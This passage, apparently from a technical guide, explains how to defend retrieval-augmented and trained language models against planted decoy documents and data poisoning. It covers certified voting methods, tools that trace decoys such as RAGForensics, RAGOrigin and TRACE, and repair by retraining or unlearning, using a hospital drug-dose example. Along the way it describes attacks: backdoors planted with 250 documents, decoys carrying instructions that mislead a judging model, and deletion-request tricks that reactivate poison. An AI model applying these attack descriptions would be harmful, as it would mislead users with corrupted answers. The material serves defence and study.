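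Real contradiction tests make mistakes, so Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result. If at most a fifth of the documents are decoys, the test's error rates are low enough, and its errors are independent, then the chance that a decoy gets through falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. The result applies only when that number is "large enough".

With eight honest documents out of ten, the condition on error rates requires that the test wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues use for this test gets about 91% of cases right on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, which doesn't establish that it meets the condition. The independence of the test's errors is also doubtful, since a decoy worded to get past the test once may get past it repeatedly.

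In simulations, comparisons between two honest answers were wrong 5% of the time, and comparisons between an honest answer and a decoy's were wrong 20% or 40% of the time. Decoys rarely got through until there were about three among ten documents, or seven among twenty. The simulations also assumed that errors were independent.

For longer lists, a second version repeatedly draws small samples of documents, giving higher-ranked documents more weight. If decoys hold 10% of the total weight and each sample contains two documents, 81% of samples should be free of decoys. With 20 samples, the chance that at least half are clean is at least 97.86%. In Shen and colleagues' tests with 50 documents, the top-ranked document alone had about 10% of the weight, while the bottom 20 together had less than 4%. The method therefore tolerates many decoys at the bottom of the list but few at the top. This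 makes it better suited to a web search engine that is hard to manipulate than to a private document store, where a decoy that contains the user's question may rank first.

### RAGSentinel

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) searches for decoys using the internal state of a second, smaller model. It runs the question through this model, first alone and then with each fetched document, and records how each document changes the internal state. It subtracts what the changes have in common, which mostly reflects the topic. Then it finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents, and discards the documents far from it. It passes at most half of the fetched documents to the main language model.

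Quan and colleagues prove that, under three main assumptions, only honest documents survive. Decoys must make up less than half of the fetched documents, the honest documents must lie close together, and every decoy must be far from every honest document. The last assumption excludes the decoys a keeper should worry about most, which look honest to the second model. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a false document need not be far from the honest ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every possible set of decoys up to a given number, and a keeper can't check its assumptions without already knowing which documents are decoys.

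RAGSentinel still had good test results. With one PoisonedRAG decoy among ten documents, the attack succeeded for 3–11% of questions, compared with 32–61% without a defence. RAGSentinel took about one second per question, while the undefended system took half a second and RobustRAG about three. When there was no attack, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy by 0–5 points with Mistral 7B and 7–15 points with Llama 3.1.

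With four decoys among ten documents, wrong answers began to outnumber right ones, even though most of the documents were still honest. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the method works, and they did only slightly better than ordinary attackers. However, these attackers couldn't run their decoys through the second model, although anyone can download it. Quan and colleagues leave that stronger attack as an open problem.

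Other systems are "certified" in a different sense. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proves a limit on how far decoys can shift the overall meaning of the fetched text, but even a small shift could change the answer, for example by altering a drug dose.

### When useful documents are outnumbered

Most of these guarantees require honest documents to outnumber decoys, but an honest document that doesn't help answer the question contributes nothing to a vote. Shen and colleagues measured the share of documents returned by Google that contained the correct answer word for word. It averaged 19%, 26% and 31% for three collections of questions, so a typical search for ten documents returned two or three useful ones. Three decoys that agree with one another could match or outvote them.

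RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are decoys. Xiang and colleagues argue that no system can do better from the documents alone, because a person who read three false passages and two true ones could not tell which to believe. Questions about obscure subjects, such as those on which chatbots cited the Pravda network, may have no certificate even against one decoy.

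### Certified numbers and the 250 documents

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents. A certificate gives a number of decoys up to which no attack can work. The true limit for a system lies somewhere between its certified number and the size of the smallest attack known to work on it, and the gap can be wide.

To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all agree. If the votes split 70 to 31, the same lead would require about 1,300 models. Dividing the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model among 500 models would leave each with 520 million tokens, enough to train a model of 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model is far too small to replace one with 13 billion parameters. The keeper would also need a way for the models to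 vote on whole paragraphs.

The digit classifiers withstood 509 changes, but they are a poor guide to securing a chatbot because a classifier can learn something useful about digits from twenty examples and has only ten possible answers. For now, certificates are suited to classifiers with plenty of data for each class and to document stores that give short answers.

### Certificates and limits per source

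A certificate is much more useful if the keeper can also limit how many records each source adds, because the keeper can then calculate the minimum number of accounts an attacker would need. Suppose each account can have at most five records in the training database. A vote of 70 to 31 withstands 19 added records, so three dishonest accounts can't reverse it, but four might. With a limit of one record per account, the attacker would need at least 20 accounts.

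The keeper could also put all of a source's records in the same part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the partition method from single records to any kind of "object", as long as the part each object goes into doesn't depend on the other objects. If each source is an object, a vote of 70 to 31 withstands 19 dishonest sources, however many records each one adds. But a large honest supplier, such as a standards body, would influence only one vote, and the keeper would still have to stop one attacker from posing as 20 sources.

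RobustRAG's certificate depends on how many of the fetched passages are decoys, not on how many decoys the whole document store contains. The hospital's attacker could therefore make the certificate worthless by getting enough decoys fetched, unless the hospital adopts the limit of two preprint passages per answer. If the other eight passages come from guidelines that outsiders can't edit, and one choice leads by at least three votes among those eight, no pair of preprints can change the answer.

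A keeper who uses the partition method can also record each answer's lead and check whether the attacker assumed in the attack model could overturn it. If the attacker can add at most twelve records, a lead of 25 votes is safe whichever way ties go. The keeper can send answers with smaller leads to a person, or have the system decline to answer.

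## Tracing and removing decoys after a failure

Suppose a clinician reports that the hospital's assistant said drug A needs no dose reduction in kidney disease, and a comparison with a trusted snapshot points to the database. The obvious response is to delete the document the answer cites. Doing that first can destroy the evidence of who added the document, where else its text went and which other answers it affected. A safer order is:

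1. Save the query, the answer, the fetched records with their ranks, and the versions of the database and both models.
2. Stop new entries from the suspected route, and pause any training run that would use the database.
3. Find the records responsible.
4. Take them out of use, keeping a copy where no system can search it or train on it.
5. Ask the failed question again, along with reworded versions and related questions.
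6. Look for other records from the same account, website or batch of uploads, and return to step 4 if there are any.

If the wrong answer could hurt somebody, the keeper should switch off answers on that subject before starting.

### Starting from the fetched records

If the system logs which records it fetches from a reference database, the hospital can start by checking ten passages instead of 80,000 documents. Without a log, the keeper would have to repeat the search, which may return different passages if the database has changed. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a tool that uses the logged query, ranked passages and answer to trace an error to a specific stretch of characters. That would help if an employee had slipped one false sentence into a genuine guideline.

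The simplest test for a decoy is to remove one saved passage at a time and ask the question again. This fails when several decoys support the same answer, because the others remain. The database's maintainer can instead give the model each passage alone, but this misses decoys that mislead only in combination, like those in the InceptionRAG attack by Zhang and colleagues.

Some decoys may also have ranked just too low for the search to fetch. Once the keeper deletes the higher-ranked ones, these move up and cause the same error. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool that deals with this by searching repeatedly. A language model reads each fetched passage and judges whether it supports the reported wrong answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The tool removes the passages that do and searches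 again, until it has as many acceptable passages as the system normally fetches.

The researchers tested the tracing method on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three collections, with five decoys per question. It missed at most 3.2% of decoys and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of legitimate passages. It can't trace attacks that cause random errors, because there is no particular wrong answer to look for.

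RAGForensics also did badly on decoys that make a system refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), it missed 54–87% of decoys from four such attacks on two collections. The researchers attribute this to instructions inside the decoys, which misled the model judging them.

Their own tool, RAGOrigin, goes down the ranking in groups the size of a normal search. It gives each group to the language model and stops once half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. With seven decoys at the top and groups of five, it would typically stop after 20 passages. It then averages three scores for each passage:

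- how close its embedding is to the question's,
- how well the passage helps a second language model predict the question,
- how likely the passage makes the wrong answer.

Finally, it splits the passages into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as decoys.

Across nine attacks and five collections, RAGOrigin missed under 1% of decoys and flagged at most 3% of legitimate passages. Removing the flagged passages cut attack success to 0–1%. Adding ten relevant documents per question after the error but before the investigation made little difference. However, many of the decoys contained the target question, which raises RAGOrigin's first two scores, so the tool may do worse on decoys that don't contain the question.

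### Reports that have another cause

Because RAGOrigin always splits the passages into two groups, it will flag some as poisoned even if nobody has tampered with the database. The RAGOrigin paper therefore suggests asking the language model the question without any passages, and attributing the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This check recognised 97% of ordinary errors in the paper's tests. RAGForensics instead repeats the question after removing the suspected passages, and treats an unchanged answer as a sign that there was no attack.

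Either check can mislead the person maintaining the database. If the answer doesn't change, the tool may have missed the decoys. A model that repeats the error without documents may have been trained on a decoy. An attacker can also report a correct answer as wrong to get legitimate documents deleted. For these reasons, a person should read the flagged documents before removing them permanently.

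### Tracing before the answer

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that looks for decoys before anyone reports an error. TRACE calculates how strongly each token in the fetched documents affects the model's tendency to begin its response with "Yes, the answer is:". It collects influential words and phrases that recur across documents, then repeats the calculation with each one as the answer. If influential tokens again recur, it raises an alarm.

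At a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of poisoned searches and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. If one search in 1,000 contained decoys, it would raise about 150 false alarms for each correct one. The researchers recommend TRACE only as a first check. At its most sensitive setting, with an 8-billion-parameter model, it caught more of the attacks than RAGForensics and took 1.1–1.3 seconds per question, compared with about 9 seconds for RAGForensics.

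| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | TRACE, balanced setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a reported error | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misses | Up to 3.2% of decoys, but 54–87% of those causing refusals | Under 1% of decoys | 12% of poisoned searches |
| False alarms | Up to 2.7% of honest passages | Up to 3% of honest passages | 13% of clean searches |

TRACE misses lone decoys, such as CorruptRAG's, because at this setting a phrase must stand out in at least four of the five documents. For the same reason, it can raise a false alarm when genuine documents agree. In 17 searches where at least three genuine documents supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. TRACE also needs access to the language model's internal calculations, so it won't work with a model that the keeper can only query over the internet.

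### Tracing a wrong answer in a trained model

When a trained model fails, the keeper has no list of fetched records to check, because any training record may have affected the model's parameters. Influence functions can rank the records by their estimated effect on the failed answer, and the keeper can then inspect the highest-ranked ones. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned records and then has the model unlearn them.

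The matrix H in the influence formula has a row and a column for every parameter, so storing it for a model with 25 million parameters would take 2,500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Researchers therefore use approximations that never write it out. They still need a gradient for every candidate record, which takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. This adds little to the training computation for an image classifier trained for 100 passes. But a large language model is typically trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so scoring all of it could take nearly as much computation as pretraining.

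Provenance can shorten the list of suspect records. If the March model answered correctly and the April model didn't, the keeper can start with the records added between the two. As with screening, scoring all the records from one source together can reveal a joint effect that individual scores miss. The strongest confirmation comes from retraining the model without the suspect records and checking whether the error disappears.

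### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the decoys from the index | Little computation | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Retrain from a clean snapshot | A training run, and the loss of newer honest records | The snapshot already contains decoys |
| Train further on clean data | Part of a training run | Accuracy recovers but the targeted error remains |
| Machine unlearning | Usually part of a training run | The planted behaviour remains, or the model loses other abilities |

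Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining can plant the same backdoor again if any decoys remain in the data. Retraining on a snapshot from before the attacker's first entry avoids this problem. With the partition method, each record affects only one of the voting models, so the keeper needs to retrain only the models whose parts contained decoys. If three decoys went into two parts, only two models need retraining.

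Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors but may not remove a particular one. Machine unlearning is meant to erase the decoys' effect without full retraining.

### Unlearning with a complete list of the poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method the exact list of poisoned training records and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. One test model was an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the other was GPT-2, an early language model, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive.

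No method matched retraining across the attacks. The table gives results for poison meant to lower the image classifier's general accuracy, with 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 and ten passes of unlearning.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses the old model as a teacher | 84.2% |
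| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10.0% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

Further training typically failed against attacks on a single image, even when the model's ordinary accuracy was close to that of a retrained model. Results also varied between tasks. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2.

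A standard test of unlearning was misleading too. It checks whether the model still responds to the deleted records as it does to records it was trained on, and most methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then added faint random noise to training records. The noise barely affects accuracy but leaves a measurable trace in the model, and they found traces after every unlearning method they tested.

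Experiments on simpler models support two explanations for why poison is hard to undo. Poison moves the parameters further than the same number of random clean records do, so reversing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. It also moves them in directions that clean records hardly affect, so further training on clean data does little to move them back.

### Later work on unlearning

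Keepers seldom have a complete list of the decoys. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get worse rapidly when the keeper has identified less than 80% of the bad records. Unlearning with Potion, which was designed for incomplete lists, reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, found that older methods of removing the effect of bad records fail predictably outside the conditions they were designed for. Those conditions are mainly the share of bad records that the keeper knows about and how much those records have in common. REM adds new neurons to the network, directs the effect of the bad records into them, and then removes or disables those neurons. It did well across the whole range of conditions,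 but was tested only on image classifiers.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reported better results with gradient ascent, in a model that summarises text. Unlearning about 1,000 detected decoys took 30–40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly affected the quality of ordinary summaries. The method takes steps a tenth the size of those in fine-tuning, and restores an earlier copy of the model if quality falls below 95% of its original level. These limits may prevent the kind of collapse shown in the table above, but the method assumes that decoys are different enough from honest records to unlearn separately.

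These results make unlearning worth trying when retraining is too expensive, but they don't yet justify using it without testing for the specific behaviour that the decoys introduced.

### When deleting the document doesn't end the error

Suppose the hospital traces the answer about drug A to one preprint, but the text has spread to two other places. The search software keeps a cache of passages fetched for common questions and reuses them for similar ones. An engineer has also fine-tuned the language model on question-and-answer pairs written from documents in the store, and four of those pairs came from the preprint. (The hospital's attack model assumed that nobody trained on the store, so it is now out of date.)

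The keeper asks the question in 50 wordings after each step. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| System | Wrong answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Before any repair | 44 |
| Preprint deleted from the index | 43 |
| Cache emptied as well | 16 |
| Model from before the fine-tuning restored as well | 1 |
| New model, fine-tuned without the four pairs | 1 |
| Control: complete snapshot from before the preprint arrived | 1 |

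Deleting the preprint changed almost nothing because the cache still supplied its text. After the keeper emptied the cache, the model received only genuine passages but sometimes repeated what it had learned from the four pairs. RAGOrigin's check for ordinary errors could miss this cause, because the model might give the false answer even with no documents. The check would then attribute the error to the model without showing that the model had learned it from a decoy.

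Searching the fine-tuning set for the preprint's hash would find nothing, because the pairs contain reworded text. The keeper needs a provenance record that links each pair to its source document. The hospital can restore the older model immediately and fine-tune a new one later. Because the fine-tuning set is small, the hospital has little reason to rely on unlearning.

### Checking that the repair worked

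The repaired system should give the wrong answer no more often than a clean control does. Even after 50 independent tries without an error, the true error rate could still be about 6%. The test should use the live system's settings and, if the keeper knows the trigger for a backdoor, include that trigger.

The tests should measure behaviour. *Position* argues that poison is meant to change what a model does, so a model that can no longer recite the decoys may still act on them. The tests should also include queries similar to the decoys. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that models that had unlearned clean records recognised slightly altered versions of them more often than retrained models did. That study didn't test poison, but a repair could plausibly leave similar traces around a decoy.

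If the repair involved more training, the keeper also needs a copy trained for the same amount of time on clean data alone. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses this control when training language models to ignore triggers. If the backdoor fades equally in both copies, the fading is not evidence that the removal method worked.

The test should also include some questions that the system answered correctly before the repair, because removing records can cause new errors. For example, the keeper may have deleted the only honest document on a subject. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack in which the attacker first adds decoys along with other records that cancel their effect, then asks for the cancelling records to be deleted. Retraining without them activates the attack, so anyone handling a deletion request should check what else the same source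 has added. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes another attack, in which the poison makes some unlearning methods fall back on full retraining, so removing it takes more computation.

The repair has failed if the wrong answer returns after the cache refills, the crawler runs again or someone restores a backup. After each of these events, and before releasing any newly trained model, the database's maintainer should repeat the questions the system got wrong.
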